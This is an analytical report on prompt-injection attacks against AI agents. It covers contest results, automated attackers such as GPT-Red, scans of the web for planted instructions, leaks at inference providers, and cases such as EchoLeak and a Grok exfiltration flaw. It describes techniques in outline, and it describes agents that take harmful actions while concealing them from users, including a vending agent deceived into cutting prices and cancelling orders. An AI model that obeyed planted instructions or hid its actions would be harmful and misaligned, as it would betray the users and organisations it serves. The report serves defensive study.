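### Two judges and the concealment rule

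In most scenarios, a participant had to get the agent to do something harmful without the user noticing. Two judges checked this. The first was a program that compared the agent's actions with the target action, such as a particular tool call. The second was a language model that read the agent's final turn, but not the planted text or the agent's private reasoning, and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always that the answer gave no sign of the planted text or the harmful action. The answer had to score above 7 on every criterion. Both judges had to agree in 32 scenarios, while seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model.

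The concealment rule reflects how people use agents. Many products show a log of the agent's actions, but the log is usually too long and complicated for a person to check, so most users rely on the final answer. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) finds that whether an attack stays hidden depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards.

The rule also lowers the reported success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also satisfied the second judge, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the attempts that produced the harmful action also satisfied the second judge, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher rate matters more for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing a contract to a stranger, because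 an honest summary afterwards doesn't reverse them.

### Differences between models

Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, as against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. The published rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the contest and advised on its design, so Claude's good result deserves some scrutiny. The contest site hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, which should have kept people from going easier on one company's models. Most models also faced similar numbers of attackers.

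Attacks succeeded most often in the tool-use scenarios (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). The coding scenarios came from transcripts of real coding sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may have seen similar material in their safety training. The order varied by model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often in the computer-use scenarios (16.2%).

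More capable models weren't reliably harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Capability would therefore account for only about a tenth of the variation between models, and with so few models even that could be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. A developer's training methods therefore seem to matter more than general ability.

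A later benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), found an equally irregular pattern among OpenAI's models. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Some attacks on GPT-5-Nano may have failed only because the model could not carry out the adversary's task.

### Attacks that work on several models

An adversary may not know which model a company uses, or may want to practise on a cheaper one. To test how often attacks that work on one model also work on others, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, which anyone can download, and 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

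How well an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it had first defeated. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, none succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. An adversary will therefore learn little about defeating a strong model by practising on a weak one, but an attack that defeats a strong model is useful against nearly all others. However, participants could reuse their attacks on different models during the contest, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

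Even an exact copy of an attack often failed the second time on the same model. *CounterSteer* (2026) measured how often attacks transferred between models in a different contest, in which teams wrote hostile emails. When a team sent an email that had succeeded against one model to a second model, it worked in 44 of 307 cases (14.3%). For two of the defences in use, the rates were 4.5% and 38.9%.

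A few attacks in the Arena needed almost no changes between targets. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Between them, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. This fits the theoretical argument that a model has no built-in way to identify the source of an instruction.

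### How close the contest comes to a real attack

Participants knew much more than an outsider would. They saw the conversation up to the planted text, and they knew the exact action they had to cause, including details such as an email's identifier. An outsider writing to the company's assistant would have to guess what an employee will ask it and which tools it has. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off filters they normally run. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

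That seems too strong, because the published rates are averages over all participants. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and an adversary with their skills would do better than the average contestant. Participants also had only one turn per attempt, so they couldn't build up an attack over a longer exchange.

Ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Dziemian and colleagues could compare the two settings only for Kimi K2, where the selected attacks succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. The other models that ran without reasoning might therefore have resisted attacks slightly better with it.

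The contest also gave the agents permission to take the harmful actions, with no controls outside the model to stop them. The results therefore measure how often a model follows an attacker's instructions. A company that had removed the dangerous permission might have suffered no harm from the same attacks.

### From one attempt to a thousand

An adversary can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is

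1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With the rates from the Arena, this gives:

| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 39% | 99% | above 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

By this arithmetic, the best models are much more resistant than the worst to an adversary who stops after ten attempts, but barely more resistant to one who makes a thousand.

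But real attempts aren't independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario if participants had divided them evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about 7 scenarios should have survived, but 24 did. Participants may have neglected some scenarios, but probably a few were fairly easy and many were close to impossible. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time against half of an adversary's targets and never against the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but a thousand attempts on a randomly chosen target would have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one success.

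Success rates also flattened over repeated attempts in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card (the safety report published with it), reported that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached that level after about eight attempts. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed.

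In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that an attacking model with a fixed number of queries succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each response than when it made separate attempts. This advantage grew with the number of queries.

In the Arena, successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so participants didn't seem to run out of ideas. For several models the rate rose partway through, possibly because someone found an attack that worked in many scenarios. The formula therefore probably exaggerates the threat from someone who keeps sending similar emails to a well-defended assistant, and may understate the threat from someone who can practise on a copy of the same product and learn from each failure.

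### Automated attackers

Practising attacks takes time, and developers now use models to do it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early attacker model for testing the company's browser agent. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models.

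OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve together. A round of training works as follows:

1. The system selects a task, a defending model and a harmful goal, such as deleting files or sending out an access key.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack for one permitted place, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. It tries the attack on the defender, reads the response and revises the text, often several times.
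3. It submits a final version, and automated checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules about what an adversary could control.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
5. Training adjusts both models, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks once the defender has learned to resist the old ones.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

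OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of the Arena's scenarios, which hadn't been part of its training. OpenAI's blog post *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Much of this advantage may come from practice. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could query the defender first. GPT-Red also sometimes saw the defender's complete record of actions, which an outsider attacking a company's assistant normally couldn't see. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack GPT-Red would miss.

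GPT-Red also defeated a system in real use, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and practised on a simulated copy. Its final message to the real agent used false information to appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

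OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, but adversaries can build cheaper attackers. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built one called PIMiner from existing commercial models, without training a new model. After each set of attacks, PIMiner records what worked, on which models and for what kinds of task, and it uses these records when attacking a new target. With about ten queries per scenario, it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 76.2% of the Arena scenarios set aside for testing, against GPT-5.1 in 61.9% and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42.9%. There were only 21 test scenarios, so the last figure represents nine successes.

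In the Arena, only 1.0% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded. That is the success rate per attempt, while PIMiner's is the share of scenarios in which at least one of about ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 1.0% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed in about 10% of scenarios, so the difference in counting explains only part of the gap. PIMiner's ability to learn from its failures probably explains much of the rest, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

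### What training against an attacker achieves

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more resistant, and it used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 Arena, run again | None |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | About 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the Arena's scenarios | Below 4% |
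| The strongest of GPT-Red's attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

The first and third results concern the same scenarios. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack people had written for older models, but GPT-Red could still write new ones that worked. The last row makes GPT-5.6 look worse than it would in normal use, because OpenAI chose hard tests and scoring errors sometimes make a perfect result impossible. The tests on the Arena's scenarios also left out the additional safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

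In August, OpenAI reported the average success rates of indirect attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna is smaller than Sol, so this is another case where the larger model wasn't more resistant. TechRepublic notes that these are shares of test attacks, not the probability that a real company will suffer a breach.

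A model trained against one attacker might still be weak against another. GPT-5.6 did well on kinds of task that weren't in this training, which suggests that it learned to resist more than GPT-Red's particular tricks. But GPT-Red generated the training attacks and was also the attacker in several of the tests. Tests with an outside attacker not used in GPT-5.6's training would provide stronger evidence.

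### Later contests and newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a finished product. This bounty is closer to the company's situation than the 2025 Arena, which tested models with their filters switched off.

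Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 that the model had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. According to figures from the system card quoted by Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Google's models have also improved. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues selected succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

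OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, it reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one in 35 indirect attacks therefore still worked, and indirect attacks are the main threat to the company's assistant.

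All these rates were measured on predecessors of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026. The trend gives some reason to expect that the new models resist injection better, but the irregular results in *INFUSE* are a reason to test each new model rather than assume it is at least as resistant as its predecessor.

### When two laboratories' rates can be compared

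The 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 0.41% for Claude Mythos 5 are not directly comparable. OpenAI averaged attacks by its own trained attacker over several kinds of task, while Anthropic's figure covers adaptive attacks on coding, the setting in which attacks succeeded least often in the Arena.

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the tests used the same scenarios, equally capable attackers and the same number of attempts, and counted success in the same way. The models also need equivalent safeguards and reasoning settings. Changing one of these conditions can change the rate substantially. In *INFUSE*, a language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, while a simpler automated check of the attacks gave 15.4%. On the Arena's scenarios, human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of cases, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%.

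Rates from one developer can also be hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, warns that scores for disallowed content generally aren't directly comparable between cards, because the test data and scoring change. In the same card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on known injection attacks through connected services, but GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%, so the test can no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI also ran the card's safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, whereas Wallace and colleagues used roughly the equivalent of high reasoning.

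The Arena avoids most of these problems because the models faced the same judges and largely the same scenarios. But three models weren't tested on the computer-use scenarios because they can't process images, and people didn't attack every model equally hard. Gray Swan has published the contest's software, though not most of the attacks. A company choosing between two models could use the software to test both on the same scenarios. It would need to write new attacks, since recent models may already resist the old ones, and give its attackers the same time and number of attempts against each model.

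## Measurements of deployed systems and the open web

Red-teaming contests measure how often attacks succeed, but not how often people attempt them outside a contest, because the organisers recruit the attackers. To find out, researchers have searched public web pages for planted instructions, tested chatbots on propaganda, examined links that launch AI assistants, and sent out prompts containing marked passwords to see who would use them.

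### Planted instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and looked for them in each page and the technical data sent with it.

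A page can contain such a phrase without attacking anyone, as a tutorial on prompt injection does. Two reviewers therefore sorted the matches, judging similar ones in groups. In Common Crawl they confirmed 12,075 of 27,860 matches, on 9,676 pages:

9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million

Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts, or about 11 per million.

Khodayari and colleagues also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. This raised the total to 15,387 confirmed injections among 31,206 matches, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases add variety but can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the queries returned only pages that matched. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts and one unusual header, X-LLM, on 1,017, so a single operator or piece of software may account for about half of the hosts.

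Just over half of the 15,387 injections were in headers, the lines that a server sends before the page itself and that browsers don't display. The reviewers accepted every match in a header as genuine, which seems reasonable because tutorials about injections wouldn't normally appear there. But many assistants probably never receive headers, so these injections may reach fewer models than one would expect from their number.

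### Who wrote them and why

Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job adverts. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar user posts, so attacks through comment sections, which Graf and colleagues simulated, are rare in this data.

The wording was repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of cases. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another, a request for a story about some topic, appeared 1,463 times, but on only two hosts. The number of injections is therefore much larger than the number of people writing them.

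The reviewers also judged what each injection was for, and could assign more than one aim:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this text or reuse this biography |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the form if you are an AI |
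| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 | Reveal the hidden instructions or a secret |

Much of the disruption that Khodayari and colleagues classify as offensive looks like self-defence. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had both disruptive and data-protecting injections (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042). Many site owners apparently wanted to keep AI companies from copying their pages and tried to spoil any copies made.

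A few injections were more dangerous. On 24 hosts, 157 injections contained commands, for example to delete files or database tables. These commands and the attempts at theft mostly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records. Another 48 injections promoted job candidates to hiring systems, as in David C's CV example.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Most were in places that browsers don't display, such as headers, code comments and data meant for search engines. Others were on the page but written in tiny text, coloured to match the background or covered by other objects.

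Among pages with an archived copy, 93% already had an injection three months earlier and 66% had one a year earlier. These figures overrepresent long-lasting injections, since one that its author removed after a week was unlikely to be in the October archive. They still suggest that many authors wrote an instruction once and did not revise it as models improved.

### How often models obey them

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injection. Each model received every page in four forms, ranging from plain text with all markup removed to the complete server response with headers, for a total of 5,200 trials. Reviewers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

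| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Produced no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page, with its structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the easiest to fool. They followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models.

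Plain text is riskier, probably because it removes the evidence that somebody hid the instruction. The source code shows that a sentence was in a comment or had a font size of zero, but in plain text the same sentence looks like any other to the model.

Some of the difference could be due to failed trials, since the longer forms often exceeded the models' input limits, and a model can't follow the instructions in a trial that fails. Excluding failed trials raises the rates to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for the complete response, still well below the rate for plain text. This correction is rough because small models failed most often and were also the most vulnerable.

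Closed models such as GPT flagged injections in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for small models. In six cases, a model flagged the injected instruction but still followed it.

By these figures, an assistant that read random web pages as plain text would obey a planted instruction about once in three million pages, and most of those instructions would do little harm. The rate in workplace use could differ because employees don't choose pages at random. The injection rate was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites and highest on much less popular ones, but job listings and shopping sites had raised rates even near the top of the popularity ranking. An adversary with a particular target would also put the instruction where that target's assistant is likely to read it.

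The low compliance rates are consistent with the higher ones from the contests. Contestants revised their attacks until something worked, while most of these authors had apparently never tested theirs on the models. The trials also involved only summaries, so a model that obeyed an instruction had no tools to send a file or spend money.

### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search finds only injections that use one of its phrases. If r is the share of all injections that do, then

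actual number = number found ÷ r

There would be 8 affected pages per million if the phrases caught every injection, and about 80 if they caught only one in ten. That share is unknown, so Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound.

The search could miss instructions in other languages, unusual wording, encoded text and text inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages that require a login, including much of social media. A site can also show harmless text to an ordinary crawler and hostile text to an AI agent, so the archive would contain only the harmless version.

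These gaps matter most for serious attacks. Because filters check for the best-known phrase in the field, a thief has good reason to avoid it, even though a prankster may still use it. A search of this kind is therefore likely to find mostly crude attacks, even if better ones exist.

Many of the confirmed injections were defensive, however, so the figure isn't a lower bound on malicious attacks. At most 1,691 injections, or 11% of the total, promoted something, gave destructive commands or tried to steal information. Counting disruption as an attack would raise that share to well over half.

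### Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint

Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each match, and then had people review the results. Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page was designed to lure agents to another page that would send them endless text. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files, but most looked like experiments or jokes by individual site authors. It saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

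Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the rise is hard to interpret. If the counts were small, such as 25 cases rising to 33, the increase could easily be chance. A few new sites could also cause a large increase, because one site can repeat an instruction across hundreds of pages.

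In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew the more alarming conclusion that attackers were already "actively" weaponising prompt injection. It described twelve cases from its own monitoring data. One involved a hidden instruction for an agent to send $5,000 to an online payment account, and another an instruction to buy running shoes. But the twelve also included a personal website with an instruction for AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

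Unit 42's most elaborate example was a scam page advertising military glasses. It contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad-review system to approve the advert. The scammer hid some of the text, encoded some of it, repeated the command in several languages, and used a script to assemble part of the text after the page loaded. Searching stored pages for common phrases would miss some of these attempts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad-review system.

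The two companies disagree partly because Unit 42 ranks an injection by the damage it would do if it worked. It gives a critical rating to a hidden comment that tells an AI system to delete its database, while Google considers similar commands unlikely to succeed. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims in Unit 42's monitoring data, but commands of any kind made up about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. The larger share of dangerous cases in Unit 42's data is unsurprising, because a security company's monitoring data isn't a random sample of the web.

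A third company, Forcepoint, describes ten cases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, including one that gave an agent complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought templates shared between websites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse but didn't take it as evidence of coordination, since people can copy phrases they see online.

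The counts look wildly different until one compares what each group was counting:

| Source | Where it looked | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl archive | 12,075 injections with any aim, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts |
| Khodayari and colleagues | The same, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts |
| Google | Several Common Crawl archives | A 32% rise in malicious cases, with no totals |
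| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | Twelve cases and the scam advert |
| Forcepoint | Its own searches of live websites | Ten cases |

Ten or twelve selected examples are consistent with thousands of mostly harmless injections. All the sources report that people are already trying this attack, and none established that an attempt had harmed a user. But the figures are of little use for estimating the risk to the company's email assistant, because none of the studies examined private inboxes or document stores.

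### Propaganda without instructions

A web page can influence a chatbot without containing any instructions, as the false documents in *PoisonedRAG* did, and a search for typical injection phrases would miss it. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. Because the sites have few human readers, some researchers suspect they exist to get false claims into chatbots' training data and search results.

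NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. Of the answers that four chatbots gave to 13 questions, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to the network.

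The choice of questions explains much of this gap. NewsGuard started from falsehoods it knew the network had published. It asked chatbots about each one neutrally, then with a question that assumed the claim was true, and then as someone who wanted to spread it. These questions test chatbots under adverse conditions. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network came mostly in answers about obscure topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered, a lack of coverage they call a data void.

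A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a chatbot repeats falsehoods in 30% of its answers about topics that only propaganda sites cover, and in 2% of its answers about everything else. If every question concerns the first sort of topic, the overall rate is 30%. If one question in ten does, the rate is

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

The same chatbot could therefore produce a rate close to that of either study. The studies also used different chatbots and graders, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from the questions. Neither rate shows how often ordinary users receive propaganda, because neither set of questions was a random sample of what people ask.

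The data-void explanation is consistent with *PoisonedRAG*, where false documents worked best when the system retrieved few correct ones. It doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, because an adversary can choose a topic that nobody else writes about. False claims about a foreign ministry's position on a major war compete with thousands of other sources, while there may be only three on a small supplier's reputation. Someone who wanted to mislead a company's assistant about that supplier would therefore need to publish very little.

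### Companies that plant recommendations

Some companies try to influence AI assistants in order to get recommended. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026), by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how they try to place themselves in an assistant's memory. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in 14 industries.

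The method usually starts with a button on a company's website that offers to summarise the page with AI. The button links to an assistant, and the link's address contains a prompt. When a visitor clicks, the assistant opens with that prompt filled in. The prompt includes a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks for advice and has forgotten the button.

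Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in web pages and emails, which works against other planted text. Here, though, the instruction arrives where the user's own words would be, so the model has little to indicate that someone else wrote it. Users could read the prompt before sending it if the assistant lets them, but people who click a button for a summary probably don't expect to check its wording.

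Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many recommendations changed. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models differ widely in how readily they store false memories, so the effect would depend heavily on the assistant. Unlike most of what the web scans found, these attempts came from real businesses with a commercial motive, and ready-made tools for building such links make them easy for others to copy. A remembered instruction that biases an assistant about a software brand is a nuisance, but the same method could affect advice about medicine or investments.

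### Marked credentials in two million prompts

Inference providers, the companies that run models for others, are also part of the attack surface because they receive the full text of every prompt, including any confidential documents in it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that, in a test between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos put marked tokens into two million prompts and found three breached providers.

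*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dragos put unique tokens, which security teams call canaries, in each prompt. The tokens were web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Nobody had a legitimate reason to use them, so if somebody did, Dragos knew that they had read the prompt and could tell from the token which prompt it was.

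Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

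A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about one in 10,000, but a given prompt's chance of leaking depended on which provider handled it and when. All the requests a customer sent through the breached provider at the wrong time would have leaked, while a customer of another provider might have lost none. The canaries would also have missed anyone who copied the prompts for their business secrets and ignored the keys, so three is another lower bound.

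Some of the leaks required no break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, explains that aggregators such as OpenRouter pass each request to one of many providers. The Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports that Dragos also tested marketplaces where the lowest-priced seller gets the request. Some sellers appeared to be individuals working from home connections. A seller who turns on logging can read and keep the prompts, and some sellers tried the planted passwords on Dragos's test servers.

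Privacy settings gave less protection than customers might expect. Many providers offer Zero Data Retention, a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them, but in two of the three breaches some of the stolen requests had that setting. Constantin quotes Moore as writing, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Dragos also found that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory had extracted web links from more than half of the prompts it sent to the laboratory's model, and from about two-thirds of those with a setting against data collection or retention.

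The model developer MiniMax gave an innocent explanation for similar behaviour. According to the Chinese edition, it announced on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, even ones marked for zero retention, then stored the links in its logs and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the routes it had identified, deleted the stored links and reported that it had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers in the requests it checked. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence of theft than the use of a planted key, because security software may open a link to check whether it is safe but has no obvious reason to log in to an AWS account and try to add users.

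OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers in response. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (access points for particular models), in some cases as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers and is checking whether any of them forward requests to third parties.

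The attackers got in through the hosting companies, and the other problems came from sellers and systems that handled prompts in ways customers had tried to rule out. None of these leaks depended on fooling a model. This supports the view that many AI breaches, at least those of confidentiality, are ordinary failures of access control and suppliers. Before this test, customers had mostly had to trust that providers were following zero retention, a governance control.

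The company with the email assistant downloaded its model, so it can avoid this risk by running the model on its own machines. If it rents a host instead, every contract the assistant reads goes to that host. The company could then put canaries in some of its prompts, as Dragos suggests, which would warn it of at least some thefts.

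## Case reports of attacks and disclosed flaws

The web scans found thousands of planted instructions but no confirmed victims. Case reports cover far fewer attacks in much more detail, so they can show where an adversary got in, what the model did, which control was missing and how the owner fixed the problem.

Headlines often fail to distinguish three grades of case. A flaw shown by researchers means they made an attack work on their own account or a test machine. An attempt seen in use means somebody aimed an attack at real users or systems, whether or not it succeeded. Harm done to a victim means a person or organisation lost data, money or control of a computer. The grade doesn't measure how bad the flaw was, so a flaw nobody has exploited may be worse than one that has led to data loss.

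### Assistants that leak what they can read

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely resembles the attack on the company's email assistant. Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's email and documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that a team at Aim Labs could steal data by sending a single email. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, so a stranger's email could enter the model's input along with the organisation's own files.

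The model then followed the instructions in the email and put private data into a web address on the adversary's server. Willison (2025) had seen this kind of attack in about a dozen products. In the version he describes, clicking the link sends the data, but Aim Labs called EchoLeak "zero-click" because it didn't depend on the user doing anything in particular. Willison blames the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta".

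Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and then got around a feature that redacts links. Copilot lacked a reliable block on sending data to outside addresses, which would have worked even after the model had followed the instructions in the email.

Aim Labs reported the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything. The patch fixed that flaw but didn't end this kind of attack. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* mentioned another attack on Copilot, in which a secret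 input made it leak a password.

That article was mainly about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in which researchers demonstrated a similar flaw. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a web page that contains encrypted instructions and everything needed to decrypt them. When a user asks for a summary of the page, Grok decrypts the instructions in its sandbox, a closed environment where the model can run programs, and treats the result as more trustworthy than text from the web. Grok then sends the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation to the adversary's server.

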